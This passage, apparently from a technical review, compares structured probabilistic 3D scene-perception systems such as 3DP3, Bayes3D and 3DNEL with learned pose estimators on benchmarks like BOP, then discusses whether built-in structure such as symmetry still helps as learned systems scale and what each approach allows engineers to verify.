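3DP3 learns the shape of an object from a few depth images that show the object alone. It divides the space around the object into small cubes called voxels and starts with a probability of 0.5 that each one is occupied. Each depth measurement gives the distance to the first surface along a line of sight, so the system can mark the voxels in front of that surface as empty and the voxel at the surface as occupied. Voxels behind the surface keep their original probability. In the experiments, five images left little uncertainty about the outside of an object, but parts of its interior stayed uncertain.

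A tree called a scene graph records how the objects are arranged. Each object's parent is either the room, in which case the object can have any pose, or another object, in which case one of the object's faces touches a face of its parent. The prior allows for imperfect contact, with a typical gap of about a centimeter and a tilt of a few degrees. For N objects there are (N + 1)^(N − 1) possible trees, which is 3 for two objects and 1,296 for five. The full version of 3DP3 gives each tree the same prior probability.

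This prior favors contact only when an object lies nearly flat. Suppose the scene is a cube one meter on each side, and the computer compares two trees, one with contact and one without, for a box at the same place on a table. If the box lies exactly flat, the contact tree gives its height about 40 times the probability density that the other tree does, and its tilt about 500 times. The contact tree must also specify which of 36 pairs of faces touch, so the prior favors contact by a factor of 40 × 500 / 36, or about 560. If the box is tilted by 20 degrees, the prior favors the tree without contact by a factor of about 6,000.

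To compare a candidate scene with the camera's image, 3DP3 renders the depth image that the scene would produce and converts both images into clouds of points. The probability density of an observed point is

C/B + (1 − C) × k / (K × V).

Here C is the share of points that the model treats as stray, B is the volume of the scene, and K is the number of rendered points. The number of rendered points within a small radius of the observed point is k, and V is the volume of a ball with that radius. With a scene of one cubic meter, a radius of one centimeter, C = 0.1 and K = 10,000, an observed point with 100 rendered neighbors is about 21,500 times as probable as one with none. The first term keeps a single bad measurement from ruling out a correct scene.

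3DP3 multiplies these densities across all observed points, which assumes their errors are independent given the scene. The alarm program made the same assumption about its sensors. If a shiny surface distorts a whole patch of neighboring points, 3DP3 will count one error many times and may assign far too much probability to a wrong pose.

### The search for a scene

Inference begins with the types of objects present. A trained neural detector can identify these, but the researchers supplied them in their experiments. 3DP3 then needs a starting pose for each object. On real images, it gets these poses from DenseFusion, a neural network that estimates them from color and depth. 3DP3 improves the poses while treating the objects as independent, then uses a Markov chain to revise the poses and the tree together.

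Some moves of the chain change the pose of one object, either by shifting it slightly at random or by proposing a pose close to one that a standard alignment algorithm has fitted to the measured points. If the object supports others, those move with it.

Other moves change the tree. The algorithm picks an object, detaches it, and attaches it to the room or to another object that isn't its descendant in the tree. It then recalculates the contact parameters so that every object stays where it was. The rendered image doesn't change, so whether the chain accepts the new tree depends on the priors, as in the example of the box, and on how likely the algorithm was to propose this move and its reverse. Once the tree records that a clamp lies on a box, later moves slide the clamp along the box, and the depth measurements of the box help locate the clamp.

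Gothoskar and colleagues prove that the tree moves leave the posterior invariant. If the chain's states already follow the posterior, they still follow it after such a move. The proof rules out a class of mistakes in the sampler's design, but it doesn't bound the error of a pose after a limited number of steps.

### 3DP3 against learned baselines

The test on real images used YCB-Video, a standard collection that shows 21 household objects in 2,949 test images. Both systems received the identities of the objects in each image. The table gives the share of accurate poses for six of the objects, counting a pose as accurate if it put the object's surface within an average of 0.5 centimeters of its true surface.

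| Object | DenseFusion | 3DP3 without contact | 3DP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Scissors | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Large clamp | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Cracker box | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Mug | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Coffee can | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

3DP3 did better than DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 objects, worse on three, and equally well on one. Most of the large gains came from comparing rendered and measured depth, and modeling contact between objects usually added a few points. With a threshold of 2 centimeters, the two systems tied on 17 objects, so 3DP3 mainly made roughly correct poses more precise. It took about 20 times as long as DenseFusion, whose estimates it used as a starting point.

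A second test used 2,000 synthetic images designed to be difficult, with stacked objects, unfamiliar viewpoints, and objects partly hidden or partly outside the picture. The baselines were DenseFusion and another network, Robust6D, and this time 3DP3 did not start from DenseFusion's estimates. With a threshold of 1 centimeter, 3DP3 beat both networks in 17 of the 20 combinations of object and scene type. For a cracker box partly outside the picture, 3DP3 was accurate 60 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for DenseFusion and 0 percent for Robust6D. DenseFusion did better than 3DP3 on the sugar box and the mustard bottle when another object partly hid them.

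These results are good evidence that structure helped 3DP3 handle unfamiliar situations better than the networks of the time. Whether it still has that advantage depends on how much the networks have improved.

### What Bayes3D changed

*Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) kept the voxel shapes and the comparison with rendered depth, but redesigned inference for graphics processors and used no neural networks. It adds objects to the scene one at a time by sequential Monte Carlo. With only one object added, it treats most of the other points as stray, then lowers its estimate of the share of stray points as further objects account for them.

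Bayes3D finds each object by searching a coarse grid of poses and then refining the promising regions. Suppose a pose has three unknown numbers and each round tries eight values for each. Three rounds evaluate 3 × 8³ = 1,536 poses and narrow each number down to 1/512 of its range. A single grid that fine would have 134 million poses. However, a coarse round can discard the region that contains the correct pose. Bayes3D reduces this risk by choosing regions at random in proportion to their scores, so a region with a slightly lower score may still be chosen.

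Bayes3D assumes that every object stands on the table and none stands on another, so once the program has chosen which face is down, it needs only two numbers for position and one for rotation. This assumption makes the search much faster, but it gives a mug in someone's hand a prior probability of zero. 3DP3 could represent such a mug because it always allowed an object's pose to be defined directly relative to the room.

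Bayes3D also infers how noisy the camera is. In a test with 19 synthetic objects and corrupted depth images, a version that assumed low noise misidentified more objects when the noise was high. The full version avoided many of these errors by treating the noise as another latent variable, much as adding a variable for power glitches fixed the alarm program.

The numerical comparisons with neural networks were much narrower than those for 3DP3:

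- In one, a single known mug stood at a fixed point on a table in synthetic images. The systems had to estimate its rotation, including the uncertainty when the handle was out of sight. The baseline was a convolutional network that the researchers trained for this task. To match Bayes3D it needed about 7 million parameters, or 27.9 megabytes, against 16 kilobytes for the models in Bayes3D.
- In the other, a cracker box partly or fully hid either a hammer or a dumbbell, and the systems had to estimate which it was. A matching network needed 12.6 megabytes. When the researchers shifted the test poses slightly away from those in training, the network got worse and Bayes3D did not.

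The paper reports that Bayes3D needed orders of magnitude less training data than the networks. This is plausible for these tasks because Bayes3D starts with a renderer and a model of the table, while the networks had to learn the effects of both from examples.

The speed test used synthetic videos of one object, filmed by a moving camera whose first pose was given to the system. Bayes3D evaluated 2,048 candidate scenes in parallel. For a mustard bottle, it processed 103 frames per second at 25 by 25 pixels, with average errors of 0.13 centimeters and 1.5 degrees. At 200 by 200 pixels, it ran at about 15 frames per second. The researchers also used Bayes3D on a robot arm with real tabletop scenes, but they only showed example results and did not measure its accuracy against a learned system.

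### Adding color and motion

3DP3 and Bayes3D compare scenes with depth images and ignore color. Predicting the exact color of every pixel would require a model of lighting, reflections and materials. *3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (Zhou, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for such a model by using neural networks to estimate which point on an object's surface each pixel shows. Its system, 3DNEL, scores a scene by how well it agrees with both these estimates and the measured depth.

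3DNEL allows an unusually clean test of structure because it uses the same trained networks as an earlier system, SurfEMB, which estimates the pose of each object separately. On YCB-Video, with networks trained only on synthetic images, average recall was 80.0 percent for SurfEMB and 84.9 percent for 3DNEL. (Average recall is the share of objects with an acceptable pose, averaged over several error measures and thresholds.) 3DNEL also made fewer than half as many large errors, which may matter more than the average for a robot that might crush something. In one image with two similar clamps, SurfEMB put both at the back, while 3DNEL placed them correctly because it looks for a set of poses that together match the whole image.

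But GDRNPP, a learned system from about the same time, reached 90.6 percent in the same setting after extensive tuning. And when Zhou and colleagues removed the learned color term from 3DNEL, its recall fell to 61.6 percent.

Gothoskar's MIT doctoral thesis, *Scaling 3D Scene Perception via Probabilistic Programming*, finished in May 2025, makes the most ambitious claim for this line of work. It presents Gen3D, which uses probabilistic models of three-dimensional matter at several resolutions, and describes Gen3D's real-time tracking as "competitive with vision transformers and 3D Gaussian splatting". Vision transformers are large neural networks for images, and Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many soft blobs and adjusts them until their rendering matches the photographs. Both are broad families of methods, and "competitive" does not imply that Gen3D was more accurate than either.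 Still, real-time tracking at comparable accuracy would be a large step beyond 3DP3.

*GenMatter* (Li, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from several of the same researchers. The system, which runs in GenJAX, represents a scene as small blobs of matter, called particles, and groups them into clusters that move together. The researchers used a standard set of natural videos to test whether particles stayed on the object they started on. On a measure of overlap that gives larger particles more weight, GenMatter scored 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.84) and CoTracker3, a transformer trained to track points, scored 0.78 (0.69 to 0.87), so the two were about equal. Without the clusters, GenMatter's score fell to 0.69.

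GenMatter ran at 0.8 frames per second with all the data and 9.8 frames per second with one in 128 data points, with almost no loss of accuracy. The faster rate is still well below that of ordinary video, and GenMatter's tracking gets worse when an object disappears completely behind another.

GenMatter did better than learned systems when objects could be recognized only by their motion. In 140 synthetic videos of rotating objects with the same texture as their background, it classified 94 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 87 percent for FlowSAM, a network that segments moving objects. Li and colleagues also showed 27 videos of moving dots to 150 people and asked whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. GenMatter's accuracy varied across the videos much as people's did (r² = 0.86), while FlowSAM's judgments had almost no relation to theirs (r² = 0.04).

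### Learned vision in 2026

BOP, the main public benchmark for comparing pose estimators, combines seven image collections, including YCB-Video. Methods receive an image and a list of the objects to locate. According to BOP (2025), average recall on objects that methods could train on in advance rose from 56.9 percent to 86.0 percent over the years of the competition. The best leaderboard entry for such objects, from March 2026, has 86.5 percent.

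A harder track tests methods on objects they have not seen in training. Each method receives a CAD model (a digital model of the shape) of each new object and has at most five minutes on one graphics processor to prepare. The table shows selected results for this track from the BOP leaderboard as of November 2026.

| Method | Submitted | Input | Average recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
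| WAPR.v2 | March 2026 | Color and depth | 84.5% | 51 |
| WAPR.v2.1 | February 2026 | Color and depth | 80.6% | 0.7 |
| FoundationPose | August 2024 | Color and depth | 73.4% | 29 |
| Co-op | November 2024 | Color | 68.2% | 3.9 |
| SMC sampler | November 2023 | Depth | 47.5% | 6.1 |

FoundationPose, a network from Nvidia, was among the strongest general pose estimators when it appeared. WAPR.v2 has since beaten it by 11 points and is two points behind the best result for familiar objects. On the YCB-Video images alone, FoundationPose scores 88.9 percent and WAPR.v2 scores 91.5 percent. 3DNEL scores 84.9 percent, even though it used networks trained on those objects. 3DP3's advantage over DenseFusion is therefore poor evidence about current networks.

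The last row of the table is a structured system, a sequential Monte Carlo sampler that Redick (2023) entered. It renders depth images from the CAD model and evaluates them in parallel, much as Bayes3D does. The sampler itself needs no training, but a learned detector called CNOS first marks each object's pixels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampler, which ignores color and had one second per object. However, Vidal-Sensors18, a 2019 method that also uses only depth, reached 56.9 percent on the same images, so the missing color can't explain the whole gap.

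Finding objects is still a weak point of learned systems. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025) found that detection in the image was about 35 percent less accurate for new objects than for familiar ones, and called detection the main bottleneck. Performance has improved in the version of the task where methods don't know which objects are present. The best entry on that BOP leaderboard has an average precision of 85.6 percent.

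General models that can describe images have been much worse at locating objects in space. R6D (2026), the workshop that runs the BOP competition, tested whether such models could draw a three-dimensional box around an object described in words, such as "the two tomato sauce cans". Before the 2026 competition opened, the best of them had an average precision of 2.6 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for two-dimensional boxes on the same images.

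Learned systems can also reconstruct objects for which nobody has a 3D model. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that predicts the shape, texture and position of objects from a single photograph. People and models together annotated its training data on a scale that the researchers call unprecedented. In tests with real objects and scenes, people preferred its results to those of other recent systems by at least 5 to 1. These preferences measure how convincing a reconstruction looks, but a robot might also need accurate dimensions, such as a mug's width to within a centimeter.

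The systems differ in what they need before they can work:

| System | Depth measurements | Prior knowledge of the objects | Training of neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DP3 | Yes | A few depth images of each | Optional detector and pose estimator |
| Bayes3D | Yes | A handful of views of each | None |
| 3DNEL | Yes | A textured model of each | Synthetic images of each object |
| GenMatter | No, a network estimates depth | None | Several large pretrained networks |
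| FoundationPose | Yes, in the BOP entry | A CAD model of each | A large set of synthetic images |
| FRTPose-WAPR.v2 | Yes | A CAD model of each | Rendered images, plus minutes per object |
| SAM 3D | No | None | A very large annotated set |

FRTPose-WAPR.v2 is closely related to WAPR.v2 and scores almost the same. According to its entry (SEU_WYL, 2025), it trains for about 4.5 minutes on each new object. Fast learning from little data was one of the strongest arguments for Bayes3D, but a learned system can now learn a new object in minutes if it has a CAD model. The learned system's general training still takes far more data than Bayes3D needs.

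### Where the networks enter

Most of these structured systems contain neural networks, and what the networks do matters a great deal for verification. In 3DP3, DenseFusion only suggests starting poses. The generative model scores every pose, and the Markov chain can in principle move away from a bad suggestion. A proof about the posterior therefore doesn't have to mention DenseFusion, although the result of a finite run may still depend on it.

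A detector that chooses the object types has more influence. 3DP3's standard procedure fixes the types before the chain starts, and no later move changes them. If the detector mistakes a bowl for a mug, the system will look for the best pose of a mug, even though the object is a bowl. Similarly, Redick's sampler can only explain the pixels that CNOS assigns to an object. A guarantee for either system would have to cover the detector too.

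In 3DNEL, the neural networks are part of the likelihood. A person can still see how the system combines color with depth, but not why a particular pixel counts as evidence for the handle of a mug. Proving that the correct pose gets the highest probability would require bounding the networks' outputs for every image in the range, which neural network verifiers already struggle to do.

GenMatter relies on networks even more. They supply its estimates of depth and motion, a description of each pixel's appearance, and the initial division of the image into segments. The generative model then treats the estimated depth and motion as measured data. Li and colleagues point out that the core of the inference program takes up only a few kilobytes, which makes that part much easier to inspect. But if a depth estimate is wrong, the inferred scene will usually be wrong too, even when the calculation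 is clear.

Bayes3D is the exception, since its behavior depends on a hand-written renderer, noise model and search procedure. It also has the most restrictive assumptions and the narrowest numerical tests. The systems in this line of research that handled color and natural video relied more on networks. This supports the capability premise only for hybrids, and it weakens the argument that hybrids are easier to verify than networks.

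### What the structure contributes to verification

The experiments show that structured systems can describe a scene in terms useful for a safety requirement. For example, 3DP3 can report that one clamp lies on a box and another doesn't. An engineer could then require that the robot never lift a box while something rests on it. However, FoundationPose uses a neural network and also returns the poses of named objects, which are as readable as poses from a sampler. A short program could use those poses and the CAD models to calculate which objects touch.

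Structure has a clearer advantage in reporting uncertainty. When a mug's handle is out of sight, Bayes3D and 3DNEL return a range of possible rotations, so a robot could look from another side before reaching for the handle. A network can also learn to report uncertainty, as the baseline for Bayes3D did, but someone has to choose the form of the answer and train the network to produce it. The numerical evidence that Bayes3D's probabilities are good comes from synthetic images. For real images, where the noise model may be wrong, the paper gives only examples.

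Contact is a limited constraint in these systems. 3DP3 uses contact to correct poses, but its model also allows objects to overlap and doesn't check whether they would fall over. Bayes3D excludes floating objects, because its program can only generate scenes with every object on the table. This limits only what the program can report, as with the household robot's cup.

A proof about behavior on real images would have to show, for example, that whenever a known mug stands within a meter of the camera and at least half of it is visible, the estimated position is within a centimeter of the true one. For 3DP3, the proof would have to show that the posterior favors the correct pose for nearly all the depth images that such scenes can produce, bound the error of a sampler that stops after a fixed time, and justify the noise model for a particular camera. Each object can add as many as six continuous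 unknowns, while GuBPI, the tool that computes guaranteed bounds, took four hours on a two-dimensional model.

The theorem about 3DP3's tree moves covers none of these steps, and the evidence for Bayes3D, 3DNEL and GenMatter is experimental. The closest result among the systems described so far is the proof for the taxiing aircraft, which covers only generated images. The measured accuracy of pose estimators on the BOP leaderboard is not a proof either, but it comes from thousands of real images.

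Checking one output at a time is more realistic. Before the robot grasps a mug, a small program could render the mug at the estimated pose and block the grasp unless, say, 95 percent of the measured points on the mug lie within five millimeters of the rendered surface. This check would work equally well for 3DP3 and FoundationPose. It needs a depth camera and a model of the object, and it shows only that the pose is consistent with the measurements.

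Another pose might be just as consistent, as when the handle is hidden. A system that keeps many hypotheses can report the alternatives to the robot, but only if its sampler has found them. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a video in which a sugar box slides behind a cracker box. With 400 particles, 3DNEL spread its hypotheses over the possible hidden positions and found the box again when it reappeared, but with 50 it lost track of the box.

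## How built-in structure has fared as learned systems scaled

Learned pose estimators now do better than 3DNEL, a structured vision system, on images where such systems once had an advantage. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that built-in structure usually loses its early advantage in AI research.

### The Bitter Lesson and its opponents

Sutton bases the thesis on four historical observations:

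1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation to search and learning.

Computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, the falling cost of computation makes far more of it available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

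Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering structure and stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". His advice applies directly to the scene graphs in 3DP3, which represent space and objects.

Sutton's argument generalizes from a few cases he chose, and vision is a less clear case than the others. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people had designed convolution to handle objects that appear in different places. The argument also barely covers problems where data are scarce and more computation can't supply them. It is only about capability, so it is no reason to expect that the most capable system will be easy to verify.

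Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and two colleagues made the opposing case in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They argue that people learn from little data because they have an early grasp of physical objects and other minds, and because they build causal models out of reusable parts. In one of their examples, a deep network learned the Atari game Frostbite from about 924 hours of play, while the professional player used for comparison had practiced for about two. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, but the network would need retraining.

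Lake and his colleagues don't insist that this structure is innate or that programmers must write it by hand. A large network that learned it in training would satisfy both them and Sutton. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that language models rely on the human knowledge in their training text, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

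### How a prior changes the learning curve

A simple formula shows when built-in structure should help. Suppose a system's error after learning from D examples is

L(D) = E + B / D^β.

B sets the size of the error that data can remove, β sets how fast that error shrinks, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A true prior can lower B or raise β, but a false one can raise E, which limits accuracy.

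The two-sensor alarm shows both effects. An engineer wants to estimate its false-alarm rate from checks on a healthy machine. She could assume the sensors are independent, measure how often a single sensor fires, and square that rate. Or she could count how often both fire together, without assuming independence. The table gives the typical error of each method in percentage points. The true false-alarm rate is 0.04 percent if the sensors are independent and 0.54 percent if they share the power glitches.

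| Checks | Independent sensors: squaring | Independent sensors: counting | Shared glitches: squaring | Shared glitches: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

If the sensors are independent, the assumption lowers B. Squaring is then four to five times as accurate as counting at every sample size, and counting needs about 25 times as many checks to match it. If the sensors share glitches, the false assumption still helps at 100 checks, because counting is so noisy with little data. But the error of squaring stays at about 0.48 points however many checks she runs, and counting becomes more accurate after about 240 checks.

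A prior therefore doesn't have to limit a system at scale. A true prior doesn't reduce accuracy, and a doubtful one does no lasting harm if the model lets data override it, as the alarm program does once it has a variable for glitches. If a prior raises β, its advantage grows with more data. Experiments are needed to show which of these happens in practice.

### Images and proteins

The best-known comparison is between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks have built-in structure for recognizing an object wherever it appears in an image, while vision transformers cut the image into patches and have to learn this from data. In the 2021 paper that introduced vision transformers, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that convolutional networks did better after training on 1.3 million images. After training on 300 million, the best transformer correctly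 labeled 88.6 percent of a standard test set, while a large convolutional network trained on the same images labeled 87.5 percent and took about four times as much computation to train.

Despite this result, convolution may help early without limiting accuracy later. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained by a different method, had already come within about 0.2 points of the transformer. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained newer convolutional networks on about four billion images, and these matched vision transformers with similar computing budgets. The best reached 90.4 percent. If convolution does cap accuracy, these networks had not reached the cap. Much less is known about stronger symmetries in vision. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) builds rotations and reflections into vision transformers.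 It suggests that these symmetries may matter most when data are scarce, but leaves open whether its results hold at scale.

Protein folding is the most prominent case in which developers removed a symmetry. AlphaFold 2, from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its architecture is equivariant, which means that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way:

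f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every rotation g. The architecture also contains triangle updates, which revise the information about each pair of amino acids by considering a third. The idea is that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

AlphaFold 3 dropped the equivariance and kept the triangle updates. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports that its developers found no benefit from equivariant architectures and instead used data augmentation, training on randomly rotated copies of the data. AlphaFold 3 also switched to a diffusion model, which forms a structure by gradually removing noise, so this was not a controlled comparison. It shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but not that removing the symmetry improved the system.

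*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), developed at Apple, went further by using standard transformer blocks without equivariance or triangle updates. Instead of searching for related proteins, which AlphaFold 2 relies on, it gets information about the sequence from a pretrained protein language model. The table shows average TM-scores, which measure how well a predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match.

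| Model | Triangle updates | Search for related proteins | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 harder proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Yes | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison for SimpleFold because both rely on a protein language model. SimpleFold, which has no triangle updates, does slightly worse than ESMFold on the first test and slightly better on the second, so triangle updates don't seem essential. AlphaFold 2 is still well ahead on the harder proteins.

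SimpleFold's architecture contains little knowledge of proteins, but models that do contain such knowledge produced most of the training data for its largest version. That version learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and more than eight million predicted by earlier models, including AlphaFold 2. Other developers still consider triangle operations worth the computation. *SeedFold* (2025) identifies them as the main computational bottleneck in folding models, but replaces them with a more efficient version instead of removing them.

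### Does symmetry still help with more computation?

Brehmer and colleagues ran a more controlled test, comparing a standard transformer with one that had built-in equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts. Each network received the positions of several rigid objects at two moments and had to predict their positions a moment later, after the objects had fallen or collided. Equivariance fits this task because the laws of motion don't depend on direction, provided that gravity turns with the scene.

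With little data, the equivariant network was much better. Data augmentation closed that gap when the standard network trained for thousands of passes through the data. With practically unlimited data, the lowest error for a computing budget of C operations was about

- 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer, and
- 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's. The standard network would need about 13 times the computation to halve its error. However, training times for the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold between the two kinds of network, partly because the equivariant software used graphics processors less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues treat the two curves' exponents as equal. The estimated exponents imply that the curves would cross at about 10²⁷ operations,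 but they are too uncertain to support that prediction.

Both networks in the comparison also had built-in structure. They treated the objects' surfaces as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole. Enforcing rigidity improved accuracy substantially in early tests.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a growing advantage in a different task. They trained networks on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. The error fell as C^−γ, with a different exponent γ for each architecture:

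| Network | How it treats rotations | γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | No built-in symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

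With a thousand times the computation, the plain network's error would fall to 37 percent of its original value, and eSEN's to 6 percent. Neither data augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved the plain network's exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to learn such symmetries on its own, "especially as we scale", which contradicts Sutton's advice. But they tested only models small enough to fit on one graphics processor. The four architectures also differ in ways other than symmetry, although adding more detailed geometric quantities within eSEN also improved its exponent.

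*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a plain network that is competitive with eSEN, although plain networks should have fallen far behind by 2026 if these exponents held for all networks. The model, PET, has 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On a benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 and eSEN 0.925 on a combined measure of precision and recall. PET was clearly better at predicting how crystals vibrate. On a collection of small molecules, a version with 190 million parameters predicted energies more accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and forces more accurately in five.

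Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found standard transformers unstable on their task, so they used a different kind of plain network. PET uses transformers and trained for more passes through the data. The low exponent may therefore reflect the particular plain network Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used more than its lack of symmetry.

PET doesn't learn every symmetry from data. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many altered copies of a structure a network would have to see to learn each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 ångström, a tenth of the typical scale of an atom:

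- A mirror image through a point requires one extra copy.
- Rotations require about 20,000 copies, which is feasible because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations.
- Shifts within a box 10 ångströms wide require about a million copies, and the network still wouldn't know what to do outside the box.
- Swapping the labels of 30 neighboring atoms requires 30!, or about 10³², copies.

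PET therefore has the last two symmetries built in, as nearly all its competitors do. Designers gain most from building in symmetries that hold exactly, are easy to enforce and are practically impossible to learn from examples. This rule is more useful than either "build it in" or "let the network learn it".

Plain transformers also learn some symmetries more easily than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers to classify objects represented as sets of points. The networks needed few altered copies of the objects to learn to ignore rotation, shifting or resizing, more for combinations of these, and many more for changes that distort angles. In networks trained on rotated objects, the attention weights hardly changed when an object turned. These weights depend on products between pairs of points,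 and some such products stay the same under rotation. The transformer thus has built-in structure that suits this task, although nobody designed it for geometry.

### Equal accuracy without the guarantee

Two networks can score about equally well and still differ in what engineers can prove about them. One test of PET involved titanium atoms in a cubic arrangement that is unstable at low temperature but so symmetric that the forces on each atom cancel. An equivariant network must predict zero force on each atom, so its simulated crystal keeps that structure. PET's predictions are very slightly asymmetric, which was enough to push the crystal into a different structure.

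Bigi and colleagues consider such changes mostly harmless and sometimes useful, since the crystal moves to a more stable state. But they can cause errors in software that relies on the original symmetry. When the researchers used PET to relax 256,963 crystal structures, 70 percent kept their symmetry under a strict tolerance and 88 percent under a looser one. Users can reduce the problem by averaging predictions over many rotations, or remove it by imposing the crystal's known symmetry on the forces.

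This is good evidence for the premise of constraint. An equivariant architecture guarantees its symmetry for every input (apart from rounding), including inputs unlike anything in the training data, whereas PET's symmetry is approximate and has to be measured. However, the guarantee is modest. It ensures that rotating a molecule doesn't change its predicted energy, but the prediction can still be wrong.

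*On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* (Ananth and Yue, 2026) proves that an energy function can have a very small average error and still produce badly wrong simulations. The proof starts with a simple crystal whose true energy is known and constructs a false energy function that agrees with the true one almost everywhere the atoms normally go, but has a deep basin in a region they almost never reach. The false function's average error shrinks exponentially as the number of atoms grows. Yet a simulation that starts in the basin stays there for an exponentially long time, and its results have almost nothing in common with the correct ones.

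Under explicit assumptions, a related failure is possible even for models with exact symmetry in which only nearby atoms interact. A bound on the energy error guarantees the correct long-run distribution if it holds for every arrangement of atoms, not just typical ones. These worst-case results don't show that PET or eSEN fails in this way, but they do show that neither a good benchmark score nor built-in symmetry can replace a proof that covers all inputs.

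### AXIOM

Built-in structure has its clearest advantage when a system must learn quickly from its own experience. *AXIOM* (2025), from the company Verses, describes an agent without neural networks that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps. The agent's built-in assumptions are that the screen shows objects, that each object moves in one of a limited number of ways, and that objects affect one another only occasionally.

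AXIOM first groups the pixels into objects by color and position. It then describes each object's motion by a linear rule of the form

next state = D × current state + b.

One rule might add a ball's velocity to its position while it is in free flight, and another might reverse the velocity when it bounces. Another part of the model learns when to switch rules, based on factors such as the distance to the nearest object, the player's action and the reward. When no existing rule fits what happens, AXIOM adds one, and it periodically merges redundant rules.

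This design lets people say what each part is for. All the objects share the same rules, so the agent doesn't have to learn falling or bouncing separately for each one. In ten games, AXIOM did better than popular deep reinforcement learning systems given the same small amount of experience. One experiment also illustrates Sutton's second observation. Setting the distance at which objects interact by hand improved scores in most games, but the researchers had to choose a new distance for each game.

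The result doesn't extend far beyond such games. The researchers designed the ten games themselves, with single-colored shapes that are easy to tell apart and motions that suit the model's assumptions. They acknowledge they have not tested AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning. A system like Bayes3D has to do much more work to find the objects in a real scene, and AXIOM's pixel model would not be able to find them.

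### Learning unfamiliar games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests fast learning on games that AXIOM's designers did not choose. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. People can solve every game. Earlier in 2026, two leading language models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. They often identified the immediate effect of an action but misinterpreted the game as a whole. These results looked like strong support for Lake and his colleagues.

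The gap then closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on non-public games. In a closely related run, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, a scaled learned system now learns new games from less experience than people do. It could draw on enormous earlier training, so the result doesn't show that it would learn as efficiently from scratch. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike tasks in a kitchen or on a road.

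The model's score depended on what it could remember. It scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only notes it had written out, and 99.9 percent in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The notes are readable, at least in principle, but ARC Prize could not see the hidden reasoning, so the higher-scoring setup was harder to inspect.

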